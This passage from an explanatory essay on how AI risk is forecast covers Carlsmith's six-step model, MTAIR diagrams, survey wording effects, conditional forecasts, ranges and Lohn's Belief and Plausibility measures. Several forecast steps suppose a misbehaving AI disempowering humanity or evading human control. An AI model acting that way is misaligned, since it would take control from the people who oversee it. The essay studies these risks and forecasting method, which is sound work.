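More seriously, the method mixes different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10% at all six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%. Most of these simulated forecasts combine the optimist's answers on some steps with the pessimist's on others, which neither person believes.

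Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Multiplying each survey respondent's own answers gave a mean of about 17%, so mixing answers from different respondents had cut the mean nearly in half. In its ransomware study, SaferAI avoided this by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert.

Whichever average is used, the survey's experts and other respondents gave similar answers at most steps and differed mainly on whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. The experts averaged 76% on this step, compared with 57% for all respondents. Measured as a ratio, Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most here, with his 40% eight times their 5%. This step would be worth breaking down further, perhaps into how quickly people would notice, whether they could still switch the system off, and whether other AI systems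 would help them.

### Diagrams and newer models

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew a network rather than a chain of steps, which allows only one order of events. It built on a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had published in 2019. Each box is a disputed claim, and arrows connect it to the claims that depend on it. The network deals with two of the objections to Carlsmith's model by showing where one box, such as how suddenly AI improves, affects several others, and by allowing more than one path to catastrophe.

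Carlsmith needed six probabilities, but a network of six yes-or-no events in which any event may affect any other needs 63. Few people could give 63 considered answers, so the modeller has to leave out most of the arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that one event does not directly affect another. Bates hoped that MTAIR would settle what the numbers should be, but the project's 2022 report mainly set out the structure of the debate and did not arrive at a probability of catastrophe.

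A model's structure can affect its risk estimate as much as the numbers entered into it. Earlier models fixed the order in which dangerous AI appears and researchers solve alignment. Another analysis allowed either order, and this change alone lowered the estimated risk by about a third.

To find good forecasting questions, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts and built "conditional trees", branching diagrams of events that would change the experts' minds about AI risk. The resulting questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, judged by how much forecasters expected the answers to change their estimates of the risk. The comparison did not measure whether those estimates became more accurate.

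Models from 2025 apply the same arithmetic to narrower harms. For example, SaferAI's model of cyberattacks multiplies quantities such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. Those inputs are also uncertain, but police reports, insurance claims and experiments can improve some of the estimates within a few years. Nobody can collect similar data on whether AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to take over the world.

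For risks of that kind, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers also use methods that don't require a probability, because there is so little evidence to base one on. Carlsmith's model can already be used partly in this way. Anyone can enter a low and a high value for each step and report the resulting range, such as the 0.7% to 19.7% above, without claiming to know where in that range the truth lies.

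### Whether the steps make forecasts more accurate

Nobody seems to have tested whether breaking AI risk into steps improves forecasts. Carlsmith's forecast covers the period to 2070. People will be able to judge his first premise or two much sooner, but that won't show whether multiplying six probabilities was better than estimating the overall risk directly. Using steps is likely to help only if people can judge them better than the overall risk, which is doubtful for premises such as the fifth.

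Breaking the risk into steps hasn't produced agreement. Twelve reviewers read the same argument and most used the same premises, but their overall estimates of the risk ranged from one in five million to more than three in four. The steps did make clear where the reviewers differed, and in a few cases they exposed two estimates that couldn't both be right.

Researchers could test accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether an AI company will report a serious security breach or whether a government will block the release of a model. One randomly chosen group would forecast each event directly, another would forecast three or four steps towards it, and a third would do both and reconcile the two answers. The third group is the most interesting, because a forecaster who gets 5% one way and 0.007% the other learns that at least one of the numbers needs more thought.

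## How wording and format change the answer

Asking for six probabilities instead of one changes the format of a question. Some much smaller changes have moved forecasts more than any of the debates did. Two questions that mean the same thing should get the same answer, and researchers can check this now, without waiting until 2100.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has some of the clearest evidence that wording changes forecasts. It reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform humans at every task and, in a separate question, when every occupation would be fully automatable. Respondents put the second date decades later than the first, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can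 do every task should be able to do every job.

| Round, and probability of the milestone | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 50% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023, 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2023, 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the survey asked when automation would become feasible, not when the jobs would disappear, so this explanation doesn't fit. Grace and colleagues themselves found the gap surprising.

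The post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* also points out that only the question about tasks, not the one about occupations, included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. If researchers who assume no disruption would give full automation an 80% chance by 2116, they would have to see a 37.5% chance that some disruption would prevent it to lower their estimate to 50%.

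The survey also uses two kinds of questions about dates: respondents give either the year for a stated probability or the probability for a stated year. Someone who expects a 50% chance by 2045 should answer 50% when asked about 2045, so the two methods should produce the same curve. According to the same post, forecasts for the every-task milestone were about 20 years later in each round when the question named the year. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate.

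In 2024, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommended pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On their own, the answers about tasks, which have had far more publicity, give at least a 50% chance by 2048. If "tasks" and "occupations" meant different things to the researchers surveyed, the pooled figure doesn't answer either question. But the 55-year range at least shows readers that they shouldn't rely on a single date.

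Comparing answers to the same wording over time is safer. Between 2022 and 2023, the every-task date moved 13 years closer and the every-occupation date moved 48 years closer. The researchers had probably come to expect faster progress, even though the 13-year shift is smaller than the difference between the two ways of asking for a date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the December 2024 round, describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

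Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that four versions of the question about human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 10% for one version and 5% for the others. Medians can hide some differences between versions, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

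### Percentages and odds

In a 2023 survey on existential risk, FRI asked for a percentage in one version of a question. In the other version, it asked for odds and gave the odds of some rare events for comparison. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the answers differed by a factor of 750,000, which is the ratio of 5% to one in 15 million. The two sides in FRI's adversarial collaboration started out a factor of 250 apart.

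People who consider something extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. With odds, one in a million is as easy to write as one in a hundred. The comparison events could also lower answers, since someone who has just read about a one-in-a-million accident may pick a number close to it. FRI changed the units and added the comparison events at the same time, so the result can't show which change mattered more.

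It also can't show which format gives better forecasts. FRI's Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's estimates of extinction risk might be too high or too low. Superforecasters in the tournament were willing to give estimates below 1%, so the format may affect them less, but that is a guess.

Researchers could test which format works best for rare events in general by asking about ones that resolve soon, such as whether a particular airline will have a fatal crash this year. They would need many such questions. Among 1,000, a true rate of 0.1% would produce about one occurrence and a rate of 1% about ten, which is enough to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. The best format for questions about extinction might still be different.

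### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025, FRI gave its LEAP panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks. To have a question it could resolve, FRI asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. FRI reported this as the probability the average expert gave the scenario, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

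But a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. If p is a forecaster's probability that rapid progress happens, the share of the panel they should expect to choose it is

p × (share who choose it if it happens) + (1 − p) × (share who choose it if it doesn't)

The same answer of 23% can therefore come from people with very different beliefs.

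| Panelists choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 44% |

The phrase "closest match" adds to the difficulty because panelists who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes still have to choose it, and someone can choose the rapid scenario without thinking AI will do everything on its list.

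The forum post raised both problems in November 2025. The blogger titotal, who had earlier criticised the *AI 2027* model, then published a full explanation of the error and discussed it with FRI. FRI corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate but does not give the probability most readers wanted. In the 2022 tournament, FRI had also asked people for their own probabilities.

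The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoids the error in its question about AGI because a majority vote of the panel is a yes-or-no event. In spring 2026, FRI also asked panelists when they expected the rapid scenario to happen. A date is easier to interpret than a share of votes, though someone still has to decide whether the scenario has happened.

### The pace of progress and its effects

A conditional forecast gives the probability or size of one thing if another happens. It can show why people disagree about an overall forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They then forecast it again under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave each scenario a probability.

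The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but the economists' overall forecasts stayed close to historical trends and to each other. For the rapid scenario, they forecast that the economy would grow by 3.5% a year by 2050 and that the richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth. Their forecasts for this scenario varied much more. Asking only for overall forecasts would have made the economists look more confident about AI's effects than they were.

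To see how conditional forecasts divide up a disagreement, suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Bob | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |

Ann's and Bob's forecasts are one percentage point apart. If both gave rapid progress a 30% chance but kept their own views of its effects, Ann would forecast 2.9% and Bob 2.3%. If they instead both expected 4% growth from rapid progress but kept their own views of how likely it is, they would forecast 2.8% and 2.4%. So 0.6 points of their disagreement come from their views of AI's effects and 0.4 from their views of its pace.

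Karger and colleagues used a statistical version of this for whole groups and found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance. The finding resembles that of the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts agreed more about AI's abilities than about its effects.

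But the result depends partly on how the researchers separated beliefs about the pace of AI progress from beliefs about its effects. The scenarios stop at 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Someone who expects slow progress until 2030 and very rapid progress afterwards will forecast high growth under the slow scenario, and the analysis will count this as a belief about effects. With scenarios for 2040, the analysis might well have attributed more of the disagreement to the pace of progress. The scenarios also describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it, so disagreements about adoption count as disagreements about effects too.

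*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with employees of Anthropic, which published the study. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But the groups differed widely in what they expected AI to be able to do by 2030. 39% of the adults expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 91% of the staff, and 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with more than half of the staff.

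So the staff and the public differ mainly about the pace. This is compatible with the economists' study, in which people disagreed much more within each group than between groups. Sacher and colleagues compared people who already held different expectations, rather than asking anyone to suppose a particular level of AI progress. Someone with a gloomy outlook might expect to lose their job and expect high unemployment without thinking that one causes the other.

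### Conditions and causes

The economists' study also shows why a conditional forecast can mislead. If AI progress is rapid, experts expect the share of US adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute only about half of this drop, roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Anyone who attributed the whole drop to AI would overstate its effect by a factor of about two. Comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one would remove influences common to both, such as an ageing population.

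Even that comparison doesn't isolate a cause if fierce competition drives both rapid progress and catastrophe. Suppose companies compete fiercely in half of all futures, and rapid AI progress happens in 60% of those futures but only 20% of the others. Suppose also that fierce competition leads companies to neglect safety, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 8%, and that the pace of progress itself doesn't affect the risk.

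| | Share of futures | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition, rapid progress | 30% | 8% |
| Fierce competition, slower progress | 20% | 8% |
| Calm, rapid progress | 10% | 2% |
| Calm, slower progress | 40% | 2% |

The correct conditional forecasts are 6.5% with rapid progress and 4% with slower progress. In this example, slowing AI down would not reduce the risk unless it also reduced competition, but a government might conclude from these forecasts that a slowdown would reduce the risk by more than a third.

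Forecasters can reveal the mistake by giving a separate estimate for each row, as in the table. Alexander describes a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional ones. Estimating them all is impractical for people, because ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. AI forecasters could do it easily, and at least one company already does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also requires someone to think of competition, because a factor missing from the table can still distort the answer.

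FRI's conditional trees use several conditions in sequence. A forecaster might give the chance that AI evades human control in a test by 2028, then the chance of a new safety law by 2030 if it does and if it doesn't, and then the risk of catastrophe at the end of each branch. The average of those risks, weighted by the probability of each branch, should equal the forecaster's overall estimate. If it doesn't, the answers are inconsistent.

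Most of the forecasts in a question tree can never be scored, because only one path through the tree will happen. Three yes-or-no questions in sequence, for example, have eight possible endings. FRI has tested only how informative forecasters expected the questions in its trees to be. Testing whether people can estimate the probabilities of the branches accurately would require forecasts on many trees with endings a year or two away.

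### Ranges

A forecaster can also give a range, such as one with a 60% chance of containing the answer. Very wide ranges rarely miss, so a good scoring rule penalises width as well as misses. For a 60% range with a 20% chance that the answer is below it and a 20% chance that it is above, the standard penalty is the width of the range plus five times the distance by which the answer falls outside it.

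Cotra's range for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours. If the true figure were 24 hours, her penalty would be 25, the width of her range, while a more cautious range of 10 to 110 hours would have a penalty of 100. If the true figure were 100 hours, which is 60 hours above her range, her penalty would be 25 + 5 × 60 = 325, and the penalty for the cautious range would still be 100.

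The evidence on ranges in AI forecasting is mostly discouraging. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and nobody can check the ranges that SaferAI's human experts gave for imagined cyberattacks. A range is still more useful than a single number for quantities such as revenue, because readers can later use it to check whether the forecaster was overconfident.

The meaning of a range is less clear when the forecast is the probability of a single event. If someone says that the chance of extinction is "between 1% and 9%, and on average 5%", they should accept the same bets as someone who says 5%. Nobody will later observe a true probability to check the range against. The range might show how much the forecaster expects new evidence to change their mind, but people who give ranges rarely explain this.

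### Evidence for and against

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different way to express this kind of uncertainty. Policymakers would still ask how likely a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, the proportion among the sides you have seen. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one, and Lohn calls this 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between the two figures represents the three sides you haven't seen.

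People who give the same probability may therefore know very different amounts. Lohn converts evidence into a probability with the formula

evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

An expert who puts the evidence for a catastrophe at 25% and the evidence against at 75% arrives at a forecast of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. The sceptics and the concerned group in FRI's adversarial collaboration could in principle have agreed on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and still made very different forecasts. If both put it at 0.05%, the sceptics would arrive at 0.1% with 49.95% against, and the concerned group would arrive at 25% with 0.15% against. Lohn thinks the two groups probably did also differ about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody asked them about it.

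The formula fails when an expert has no evidence against a catastrophe. If the expert assigns 1% to evidence for it and leaves 99% unknown, the formula gives a probability of 100%, which is absurd. So it's better to ask experts for the probability separately than to calculate it this way.

Combining experts' forecasts is also difficult. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and calculates a combined estimate under various assumptions about their remaining uncertainty.

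| Assumption about the rest | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | 32% | 100% |
| It is evidence against, and the analyst discards contradictions | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It is evidence against, and the analyst treats contradictions as ignorance | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, evidence for a catastrophe is absent only if both experts have none, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. In the other two, both experts point to a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, and they contradict each other with a weight of 29%. Discarding the contradictions and rescaling the rest raises 3% to 4.2%. The analyst's assumptions can thus change the combined Belief by a factor of more than ten, from 3% to 32%. All three calculations also treat the experts as independent, but people who have read the same papers about AI are not independent.

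Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that people may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice. Nobody has yet tried the method on AI risk, although Lohn notes that the researchers who ran FRI's risk studies have since called for giving more weight to alternatives to probability. The two extra questions would be useful even without the combination rules. An official who hears "25%" would also learn whether the expert has strong evidence on both sides or hardly any, and in the second case might fund more research first.
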